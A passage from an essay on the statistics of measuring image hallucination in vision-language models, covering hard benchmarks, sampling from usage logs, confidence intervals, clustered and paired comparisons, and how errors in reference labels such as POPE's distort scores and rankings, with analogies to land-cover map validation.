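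The filter also deletes many sound questions. If three models guessed blindly and independently at questions with five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would delete all of those. The remaining questions are also not a fair sample of those that require sight. On MicroVQA, which has five options, GPT-5.1 with the images scores 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter probably kept many questions whose wording pushes models towards a wrong answer. The set also depends on which models take part, since adding a fourth would delete more questions and change every model's score. Asadi and colleagues accept this, and say that B-Clean scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

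### The case for hard sets

The builders of hard benchmarks can reply that they were not trying to estimate how often models hallucinate in use. One example is enough to show that a fault exists, and a cluster of fifty similar images shows that it is systematic. A random sample would be a very inefficient way to find it. A hard benchmark also leaves room to measure progress. Augustin and colleagues point out that models now score so high on POPE, and its labels contain so many errors, that it barely separates them.

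Hard sets are also useful for repairing models. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on images that DASH had found, its accuracy rose by 11.6 points on DASH-B and by 2.2 points on the object questions of AMBER, another benchmark, but fell by 0.8 points on POPE. The training images did not overlap with DASH-B, but the same search had produced both, so the AMBER gain is better evidence that the repair generalizes.

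I find the reply convincing as far as finding faults goes, but less so for comparing models.

In the table of false-yes rates, GPT-4o-mini does best of the four models on DASH-B and worst on POPE, while PaliGemma 2 does the reverse. If POPE represented everything outside the hard stratum, GPT-4o-mini would hallucinate less overall only when hard images made up more than about 11% of use. A comparison on a hard set therefore settles which model is better in use only if the winner is at least as good on everything else.

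### Logs of real use

The map analogy fails at the sampling frame, the list or area from which a sample is drawn. All of a map's pixels exist before anyone validates it, so it is easy to give each one a known chance of selection. But no list exists of the images that people will send to a VLM next year, and an area frame doesn't help because those images have no boundary that could be drawn on a map.

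The nearest substitute is a log of past questions. A random sample from last month's log supports a claim about last month just as a sample of pixels supports a claim about a map. Applying the result to next month assumes that the questions will be similar. With strata, the company can easily check part of this assumption by recounting the weights every month, without checking any new answers. If the share of hard images in the example rose from 10% to 15%, the estimate would go from 3.8% to 4.7%. But recounting can't reveal a new kind of image within a stratum.

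A sample drawn from logs also misses conversations that the company can't use for privacy reasons, and these may well be the ones with medical scans and identity documents. The company could report what share of the log it had to leave out, as map validators do for areas hidden by clouds. A user's second question often depends on the first answer, so if the log comes from an older model, a new model would have received different follow-up questions.

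OpenAI already uses logs to estimate other kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with the model, has separate sections for challenging prompts and representative ones. The online edition, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, estimates that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs will not violate the harassment policy, based on the distribution of conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A score on a hard set could not support this estimate, because the estimate describes a population of real conversations.

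OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another use of logs, in which the company simulated the new model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly warn that a global map's overall accuracy may not hold in a particular country.

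### Image hallucination in system cards

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made such an estimate for image hallucination in their September 2026 cards. The vision tests in the Astra card measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, so a model could pass all of them and still describe objects that aren't in the image.

The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a test of factual hallucination and four multimodal capability tests, but no section on image hallucination. An automated behavioural audit found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", but the card's summary gives no rate. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a web summary titled *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists a score of 93.8% on input hallucination with missing context,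 up from 80.8% for the best earlier model. That score is closer to a result from Asadi and colleagues' missing-image test than to an error rate for images the model was given.

The Astra card includes a hallucination test on factual errors. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing a factual error, removed identifying details, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The company warns that the results "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), complained that the card doesn't give the number of test items. Tyukavina and colleagues would require that number, along with the population size and the selection method.

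As in DASH-B, the cases were included because a model failed on them, which complicates the comparison with older models. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it does not state which earlier models the flagged conversations came from, and if some came from Sol, Sol is at a disadvantage on those. OpenAI makes the same point about its jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help), where it expects older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

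Flagging adds its own bias, because users have to notice an error before they can report it. If a laboratory built an image test from flagged errors, it would miss most of the errors in descriptions given to blind users, who often cannot check a description against the picture.

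## How precise is a reported rate?

Two random samples from the same population rarely give exactly the same rate. This matters for the random version of POPE, because its questions about absent objects are a probability sample and good models get nearly all of them right. Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 models on it. A leaderboard would rank PaliGemma 2 (3B) above the older PaliGemma, and both above InternVL2.5-78B, because they wrongly answered "yes" to 10, 11 and 12 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, respectively.

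### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically varies from one random sample to the next. For a share p of n independent answers, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every benchmark score. Miller has to assume that the questions were drawn from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

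The formula gives PaliGemma 2 a rate of 0.67%, with an interval from 0.25% to 1.08%. But it assumes that estimates scatter evenly around the true rate, and for rare errors they don't. One error in 500 answers gives an interval from −0.2% to 0.6%, although a rate can't be negative. No errors in 500 gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, although the true rate is still uncertain. If the true rate were 0.2%, 37% of samples of 500 would contain no errors, so the 95% interval would miss the true rate at least 37% of the time.

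Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using the simple formula on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For hallucination, the number of errors matters too. POPE's 1,500 questions are plenty for the formula if a model fails on 180 of them, but not if it fails on only ten.

The Wilson interval handles small counts better. It includes every true rate under which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from that true rate rather than the observed one:

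(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 1.2% for 10 errors in 1,500, and from 0.5% to 1.4% for 12. These intervals overlap so much that the leaderboard order of models with such similar error counts is close to meaningless. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which tests VLMs with questions like POPE's, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also suitable and would give 0.3% to 1.2% for the 10 errors.

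If a model makes no errors in n answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n answers in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that never hallucinates in 500 answers could therefore have a rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 errors in a million answers. Tyukavina and colleagues give map validators the same warning, using a method that gives somewhat lower limits than the rule of three. By their method, a class with no commission errors in a sample of 100 could still have an error rate of 2.3%, and with a sample of 20 the rate could be 10.9%.

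### Questions that share an image

These formulas treat every answer as independent, but POPE asks three questions about absent objects for each image. A dark or cluttered photograph might mislead a model on all three. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster, and measure the loss of information by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per image and ρ is the within-cluster correlation. It is 0 if an error on one question makes errors on the same image's other questions no more likely, and 1 if a model always gets all of an image's questions right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For LLaVA-1.5-7B's false-yes rate of 12.1% on the adversarial version, the possibilities are:

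| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,500 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1,250 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 938 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | 3.0 | 500 | ±2.9 points |

Which row applies depends on how the model's 182 errors cluster by image, which anyone with the individual answers can calculate. Miller gives a formula that also works for clusters of unequal size, and applied it to real results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

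Pooling the three versions of POPE makes the problem worse because they share the same 1,500 "yes" questions. In Neuhaus and Hein's tables, PaliGemma 2 (3B) correctly answers "yes" to 1,195 of them in every version. A recall figure based on all 9,000 questions counts each of these 1,500 answers three times, so the simple standard error, calculated from 4,500 answers, is too small by a factor of √3.

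Map validators sometimes accept this loss of precision to save money. In cluster sampling, they label pixels only inside selected blocks. Map errors tend to occur side by side, so at a correlation of 0.5, labelling all nine pixels in a block gives only as much precision as labelling 1.8 independent ones. In two-stage sampling, validators instead label a random few of the pixels in each selected block, which saves work and reduces the loss.

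The random version of POPE is also a two-stage sample, with images in place of blocks and objects in place of pixels. At a correlation of 0.3 within images, asking about all 75 or so absent kinds of object in each of the 500 images would take 37,500 questions and give the same precision as about 1,620 independent ones. Asking three questions about each of 1,000 images would give the same precision as 1,875 independent questions. Adding images generally improves a benchmark's precision more than adding questions about each image.

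### Comparing two models on the same questions

LLaVA-OneVision made 20 errors on the random version of POPE, twice as many as PaliGemma 2 (3B). Both models answered the same questions. If they had answered separate random samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to 1.4 points, so the gap could be luck. A paired comparison instead counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help to separate the models. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is as likely to favour one as the other.

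Suppose LLaVA-OneVision failed on the ten questions that PaliGemma 2 failed and on ten more. All ten disagreements would then favour PaliGemma 2, and equally good models would produce a split that uneven only 0.2% of the time. If the two models failed on different questions, there would be 30 disagreements, split 20 to 10, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Both figures ignore clustering. The error totals are the same in the two cases, so researchers need to publish the individual answers as well. For the models with 10 and 12 errors, no pattern of overlap would be strong evidence that one is better. Even in the clearest case, they would disagree on only two questions, and equally good models would have both disagreements favour the same model half the time.

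Pairing works best when two models tend to miss the same questions. If their standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the variance of the difference. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula, which is useful for a metric like CHAIRi, where the number of objects mentioned also varies. The researcher draws images at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the difference between the models on hundreds or thousands of such sets and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole images, with all their questions, is important because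 drawing single questions would treat questions about the same image as independent. The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval when a model makes no errors, because every new set is also free of errors.

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, used a paired bootstrap over images to test a method that edits a model's weights. On 1,000 images, one form of the edit lowered the CHAIRs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.17 points, with an interval from 1.33 to 2.95. It also lowered CHAIRi by 0.67 points, but that interval just includes zero, although the paper describes the drop as significant. On Pixtral-12B, the main form of the edit lowered CHAIRs by 0.36 points over 4,946 images, with an interval from a fall of 0.85 to a rise of 0.17. In the main results, CHAIRs fell on all three models tested, but the Pixtral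 improvement could easily be noise.

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can resolve ambiguity by combining text, images and sound. Its 327 questions form 86 groups that each share a scene, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every question in it correctly. Kang, Wang and colleagues resampled by scene, and they report that differences of three points or more in this score are statistically significant. I doubt it, because three points is fewer than three groups out of 86. In an exact paired test, two models must differ on at least six groups, all in favour of the same model, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

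### Planning the sample size

Validators can also run the formula backwards to find how many cases they need for a margin of error d:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of 2 points, Tyukavina and colleagues calculate a required sample size of 864. The formula does not include the size of the map, and they correct the common belief that a sample should cover a certain percentage of the population. The same sample of 864 answers would be enough for an app that answers a hundred thousand questions a year or one that answers a billion.

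Estimating the rate of a rare error requires far more cases if the margin has to be small relative to the rate. A standard error of one tenth of the rate requires a sample of 100 for a rate of 50% and 3,233 for a rate of 3%, and would require about 14,900 for PaliGemma 2's rate of 0.67%. Detecting the difference between models with true rates of 0.67% and 0.80% would require even more, about 64,000 independent questions for each model to have an 80% chance of success without pairing.

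Stratification can reduce the number of answers needed. In the earlier example of a question log, where 10% of the images were hard and the overall hallucination rate was 3.8%, a margin of 1 point takes about 1,400 answers with simple random sampling and about 1,060 with the best split between ordinary and hard images. Choosing that split requires a guess at the rate in each stratum, but a pilot sample may find no cases in a stratum where some exist. In a pilot study of forest loss in Nepal, Tyukavina and colleagues checked 100 places in each of six strata and found no loss in the interior of stable forest. A rate of zero would have assigned no further sample to that stratum, so they used 0.01% for planning, since 100 places without loss don't prove that the stratum has none.

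### Variation between runs and prompts

A confidence interval for sampling error covers only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Most chat models also generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can give a different score. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, warns that one model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

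Miller separates the two sources. The variance of a score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

Asking each question K times divides the variance between runs by K but leaves the variance between questions unchanged. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. For yes/no questions, the evaluator can instead score the probability the model gives to the right answer, which eliminates the variation between runs.

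Some papers measure only the variation between runs. *VL-Calibration* (2026) ran a model five times with different random seeds and tested whether its improvement was statistically significant across the runs. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky seed, but the gain could still be specific to the benchmark's questions.

The wording of the prompt is a third source of imprecision. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied it by applying two checks from psychological testing to existing hallucination benchmarks, which they gave to 20 versions of nine VLMs. For test-retest reliability, they ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlated the models' two sets of scores. For parallel-forms reliability, they correlated the original scores with scores on a reworded version. They also compared the automatic scores with human evaluation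 of a sample of answers, and built their own benchmark, HQH, with 4,000 free-form questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation on repeating | Correlation on rewording | Correlation with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | Yes/no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, caption part | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
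| MMHal | Free-form | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Free-form | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

POPE gives almost the same scores when repeated, but those scores barely predict the scores when its questions are reworded. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% because it answered "no" to 98% of the reworded questions. For captions, the main problem was that rewording the prompt changed their length. InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL wrote 105 words on average for "Describe the image." and 10 for "Provide a description of the image.", and its CHAIR score fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

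The contrast between yes/no and free-form questions is less clear than it looks in the table. Yan and colleagues reworded free-form questions with synonyms, but turned yes/no questions into negative ones with the opposite answer. A model that can tell there is no dog in an image might still answer a negated question about the dog wrongly. The correlation of 0.36 also comes from only 20 models, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the models are closely related.

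Newer studies have quantified the effect of wording. Kang and colleagues tried three paraphrases of their standard prompt, and the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations scored by a judge model. Standard errors that accounted for the choice of judge and the phrasing of prompts were two to three times as large as the simple ones. Messing also found that simple 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of cases grows.

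Suppose, for example, that rewording the prompt shifts a false-yes rate of 12% by 2 points in a typical case. With 1,500 independent questions and one prompt, the simple margin is ±1.7 points, but the true margin is ±4.3. With 15,000 questions, the simple margin shrinks to ±0.5, but the true margin only shrinks to ±4.0. The simple interval then contains the average rate across prompts about 20% of the time, down from 55%. Putting the original 1,500 questions in ten different wordings would instead reduce the true margin to ±2.1. Neither more questions nor more wordings would correct a bias from wrong reference labels.

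## What happens when the reference labels are wrong?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the reference labels as correct, but people assign those labels and make mistakes. Tyukavina and colleagues illustrate how much a few mistakes matter with a case that Giles Foody, a geographer at the University of Nottingham, published in 2010. In this case, a class covers 20% of the land, the map is 90% accurate, and the reference labels are 95% accurate.

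### A map checked against imperfect labels

Call the class forest and take 1,000 pixels. Suppose that the map is right on 90% of the forest and 90% of everything else, and that the reference labels are wrong on 5% of the pixels in every group:

| Truth | Map | Pixels | Labelled "forest" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Forest | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Forest | Other | 20 | 19 | 1 |
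| Other | Forest | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Other | Other | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **230** | **770** |

The map's true precision is 180/260, or 69.2%, and its true recall is 180/200, or 90%. But validators can't see the first column. They label 230 pixels as forest, or 23% of the land. The map and the labels agree on forest at 171 + 4 = 175 pixels, so precision appears to be 175/260, or 67.3%, and recall 175/230, or 76.1%.

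Recall falls so far because 40 of the 230 "forest" labels are on pixels without forest. The map correctly shows 36 of those pixels as "other", but each one counts as forest that the map missed. Precision hardly changes because the wrong labels make nine of the map's correct forest pixels count as errors and four of its errors count as correct.

The apparent share of a class depends only on its true share π and on the labels:

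apparent share = π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − c)

Here s is the share of forest pixels labeled forest, and c is the share of other pixels labeled other. For a rare class, the second term makes up most of the total. Tyukavina and colleagues also take an extreme example from Foody, in which a class covers 0.5% of the land and the labels are 80% accurate. The class then appears to cover 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.2 = 20.3%, more than 40 times its real extent. Only about 2% of the pixels labeled as that class belong to it.

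Recall is independent of how common a class is only when the reference labels are perfect. In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) simulated a classifier with a true recall of 85%. As the class became very rare, its apparent recall fell to 15%. At that point nearly every positive reference label was wrong, so the apparent recall was the classifier's false-positive rate of 15%.

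For a yes/no test of a VLM, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. If the model is wrong on a share m of the questions and the labels are wrong on a share e, independently of the model, then

apparent error rate = m + e − 2me

With labels that are 99% right, a model that fails on 20% of questions appears to fail on 20.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. A model that fails on 1% appears to fail on almost 2%, and half of its apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Labels that are good enough when a benchmark comes out can therefore be too poor a few years later, when models have improved.

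### The relabelling of POPE

To check the labels that POPE took from COCO, two people looked at all 500 images again for Neuhaus and Hein and agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question:

| POPE questions | Label right | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random version | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular version | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
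| "No", adversarial version | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from objects that look alike. COCO's annotators had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels are mostly for objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. These wrong "no" labels are more common in the popular and adversarial versions, which ask about objects that are likely to be somewhere in the scene. Other questions are ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions, and called the result RePOPE.

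They then scored 17 models with both sets of labels. In the random version, every model's false positive count rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.1. The count for InternVL2.5-26B rose from 60 to 111, and the count for PaliGemma 2 (3B) rose from 10 to 29. In the adversarial version, the count fell for most models because some of the objects they had supposedly hallucinated were in the picture. The count for InternVL2.5-26B fell from 361 to 317.

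In the random version, relabelling raises PaliGemma 2's false-yes rate from 0.7% to 1.8%, above the whole confidence interval calculated earlier, but it also changes which questions the rate describes. About 139 questions moved from "yes" to "no", and they were not a random sample of absent objects. In the earlier example of an image with five recorded kinds of object, each absent kind has a 4% chance of appearing in a question and each recorded kind has a 60% chance, so a question that moved should count for a fifteenth as much as an original "no" question. With that weighting, PaliGemma 2's rate is at most 0.8%. The original figure was about right, or too high, for random absent objects, and the 29 errors mainly show that the model errs much more often on lookalikes.

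### Why the ranking changed

The F1 ranking, averaged over the three versions, changed a lot:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | Recall | Precision | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 93.5% → 99.0% | 87.1% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 91.3% | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 86.3% → 95.3% | 93.9% → 93.1% | 89.9% → 94.2% | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 83.1% → 93.4% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 88.7% → 94.1% | 12 → 2 |
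| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 41.2% | 79.7% → 90.1% | 96.8% → 96.0% | 87.4% → 92.9% | 14 → 4 |

The models that moved up answer "yes" less often. Wrong "yes" labels penalize these models for correct "no" answers, while wrong "no" labels penalize models that readily answer "yes" when they are right. POPE had about 139 wrong "yes" labels and only 5 to 39 wrong "no" labels, depending on the version, so the errors mostly lowered the scores of models that answer "yes" less often. By the original labels, InternVL2.5-78B had missed 254 objects. In the random version, at least 185 of those misses disappeared with the new labels, compared with 89 or slightly more for the 26B model.

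If the two kinds of mistake had been equally common and unrelated to the models' answers, the models' ranking by accuracy would not have changed. With 5.5% of each kind of label wrong, a model with 90% accuracy would appear to have 85.6%, and every other model's score would move towards 50% by the same proportion. To judge the damage, readers therefore need the error rate for each kind of label as well as the benchmark's average.

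Results from a newer system suggest how many of today's apparent errors are really label errors. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) runs a small VLM first and a larger one only when necessary. On POPE, the small model answered 3,899 questions alone because it was at least 98% confident and proposed no part of the image to zoom in on. Under the original labels, 234 of these answers are wrong. With RePOPE's labels, 137 of the 234 become right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong.

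This evidence is somewhat weaker than it seems. In 225 of the 234 cases, the model said that an object labelled as present was absent. The three versions share those questions, so the 225 are probably 75 questions counted three times. The model was also very sure of these answers, and label mistakes are more likely than usual among such answers. Over all 9,000 questions, SpecLook's apparent errors (with DeepEyes-7B as the larger model) fall from about 820 to about 400 with RePOPE, partly because RePOPE has 815 fewer questions.

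The wrong labels also made the system's reliability score, which is meant to rank right answers above wrong ones, look worse. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a faster variant of SpecLook ranked the right one higher 80.5% of the time under POPE's labels and 89.6% under RePOPE's.

Neuhaus and Hein checked every label, which matters for fairness. If they had checked only the questions that a model they favoured got "wrong", their corrections could only have raised that model's score, because the label errors in its favour would have remained.

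### Mistakes that labels and models share

Foody's case assumes that errors in the reference labels are independent of errors in the map. That is plausible if, for example, surveyors label the land on foot and sometimes misread their notes. Foody warns that errors are likely to be correlated when the two labelling processes are similar, as when an interpreter labels a sharper image of the same place. If the program labels cloud shadow as water, the interpreter may make the same mistake.

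Correlated errors push the results the other way. Suppose the labels in the 1,000-pixel example are still 95% accurate, but all 50 wrong labels fall on pixels where the map makes the same mistake:

| | True value | Independent label errors | Label errors all shared with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forest | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 86% | 95% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 67.3% | 84.6% |
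| Recall | 90% | 76.1% | 95.7% |

Even very good labels can have this effect. In one of Foody's simulations, based on published error rates for maps of surface water, the labels missed less than 4% of the water and almost never marked water where there was none. The classifier's true recall was 85%, but it appeared to be nearly 89% when its errors were correlated with those in the labels.

POPE's label errors are also correlated with the models' errors. When asked about the roughly 139 absent objects that COCO's annotators had recorded as present, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for at least 51, or 37%. By comparison, it answered "yes" to 4% of POPE's own questions about absent objects in the random version and 24% in the adversarial version. This correlation is to be expected, because the annotators and the model worked from the same photographs, in which a scooter can look like a motorcycle.

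Radoux and Bogaert (2020), in *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, tested how correlated errors affect a comparison. They treated a land-cover map of Wallonia, in southern Belgium, as the truth. They then generated six worse maps from it, with accuracies between 79.8% and 93.3%, and several sets of reference labels with known faults.

Reference labels that were about 90% accurate, with independent errors, lowered the maps' apparent accuracy by 7.4 to 9.3 points but did not change their ranking. Radoux and Bogaert then made reference sets that each copied half of one map's errors, and that map ranked first every time. This happened even with a map that was only 80.8% accurate, 12.5 points below the best. Its apparent accuracy rose to about 90%, while the best map, which was right where those labels were wrong, dropped to about 84%.

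When two models are close in accuracy, labels that copy far fewer than half of the weaker model's errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose two models are right on 92% and 90% of a set of yes/no questions, and the labels copy some of the weaker model's errors but have no other faults. If the better model does no worse than usual on the mislabeled questions, the weaker model scores higher once just over 1% of all labels are wrong.

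### Labels from a related model

Annotation is expensive, so benchmark builders are tempted to use a model to write the reference labels or to remove questions whose labels look doubtful. If that model is related to one of the models under test, the two will probably make many of the same mistakes. Even models with different roles in one system can make correlated errors. On 6,294 questions, Ding and Zhang found a correlation of 0.43 between the errors of their small and large models, which rose to 0.54 when both models were given the same close-up.

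The effect can be calculated. If a labelling model is wrong on a share e of the questions and a tested model on a share m, and their errors have a correlation φ, they are both wrong on a share

both wrong = m × e + φ × √(m(1 − m) × e(1 − e))

In a yes/no test, the tested model gets credit for every one of these shared mistakes. Suppose that the labelling model is wrong on 10% of the questions, and that it either writes the labels itself or removes every question on which it disagrees with a correct human label:

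| | Related model | Better, less related model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation with the labelling model's errors | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Apparent error rate, labels written by the model | 10.3% | 13.1% |
| Apparent error rate, questions filtered by the model | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The worse model gets the better score in both cases. Filtering removes nearly half of the related model's errors but less than a third of the other model's, so it distorts the comparison even though every remaining label is correct. The related model's score of 10.3% in the third row happens to be almost exactly right, but the ranking of the two models is still wrong.

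Tyukavina and colleagues advise map validators against using automated reference labels. They also say that human labels can become correlated with a map if the same interpreters labelled its training data, or if they know what the map shows at the place they are labelling. An annotator who edits a VLM's draft description is in much the same position as an interpreter who has seen the map, because a plausible invented detail is easy to leave in.

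Radoux and Bogaert add that validation data should not be a subset of the training data and should, if possible, come from a completely different source. POPE uses COCO's validation images, but a model trained on other COCO images could still learn the COCO annotators' habits, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle. It would then get credit for repeating those habits when scored against the original labels.

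### A few good labels or many poor ones

More labels of the same quality don't reduce the bias, so Tyukavina and colleagues recommend that validators focus on improving label quality once the bias is larger than the confidence interval. Drawing on Radoux and Bogaert, they state that 100 labels with 99% accuracy are better than 10,000 with 95% accuracy.

The measure behind this is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. It combines bias and sampling error:

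RMSE = √(bias² + standard error²)

For the map in the first example, with a true accuracy of 90% and independent label errors, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Labels | Bias | Standard error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with 95% accuracy | −4.0 points | 0.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 with 99% accuracy | −0.8 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

The advantage of better labels is greater for rare errors. If a VLM answers 1% of yes/no questions wrongly, the error rate estimated from the 10,000 poorer labels would be about 5.9%, which is 4.9 points too high, while the RMSE with the 100 better labels is about 1.7 points. Neither set is good enough to measure a rate of 1%, which requires both careful labels and a large sample.

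But that advice is for measuring one system's accuracy, and it can be wrong for choosing between two systems. Label errors shrink the gap between two models without reversing it if they are independent of the models' errors and equally common for both labels. If the models' true accuracies are 92% and 90%, labels with 95% accuracy reduce the gap from 2 points to 1.8, and 10,000 of them would be enough to detect it clearly. With 100 near-perfect labels for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, too large to detect the gap. Radoux and Bogaert likewise accept a large, imperfect reference set for ranking maps, but only if its errors are independent of those of every map being compared.

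### Correcting with a small trusted subset

A benchmark builder who can't afford to relabel everything can carefully relabel a random subset and use it to estimate how often the other labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, a correction is then straightforward. Solving the earlier formula for the true share gives

true share = (apparent share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

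In the forest example, s and c are both 0.95. The map calls 260 pixels forest, and 175 of those, or 67.3%, are also labeled forest. The formula corrects this share to (0.673 − 0.05)/0.9 = 69.2%, or 180 pixels. Of the other 740 pixels, 55 are labeled forest, and the formula estimates that 20 really are. The corrected counts give a precision of 180/260 = 69.2% and a recall of 180/200 = 90%, which match the true values exactly.

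When the map's errors are correlated with the label errors, the same correction makes the estimates worse. If the map shares all 50 label errors, the correction raises the apparent precision from 84.6% to 88.5%, further from the truth, and gives an estimate of minus 30 forest pixels among the 740. That negative count is at least a clear sign that something is wrong. With weaker correlation, the result would be biased in the same direction but look reasonable.

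Checking whether the system's errors are correlated with the label errors requires three labels for each case in the subset: the system's answer, the ordinary reference label and the trusted label. The errors are correlated if the system answers "yes" for absent objects much more often when the ordinary label is wrong than when it is right. RePOPE provides trusted labels for POPE, and by this test InternVL2.5-26B's errors are correlated with the errors in POPE's original labels.

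Radoux and Bogaert's own correction doesn't assume independence. They used 800 ordinary reference labels and added trusted labels for 100 of the same places. Their method estimates how common each combination of map label, reference label and true label is, in three steps:

1. It finds the most even spread of probabilities (the one with maximum entropy) that fits both the map's agreement with the 800 reference labels and the reference labels' agreement with the 100 trusted ones.
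2. It repeats this with the added condition that the map's errors and the reference errors are independent.
3. It mixes the two results in whatever proportion best matches the 100 places where all three labels are available.

They tested the method on 48 combinations of maps and reference sets. The average RMSE of the estimated accuracy was 4.9 points with the 800 ordinary labels alone, 3.3 with the 100 trusted labels alone, and 2.9 with the method, which combines the two. But in 12 of the 48 cases, the trusted labels alone did better than the combined method, mainly when the map was very accurate and the ordinary labels were poor. A strong VLM tested on mediocre labels is in that situation, so its evaluators may do best to ignore those labels and add more trusted ones.

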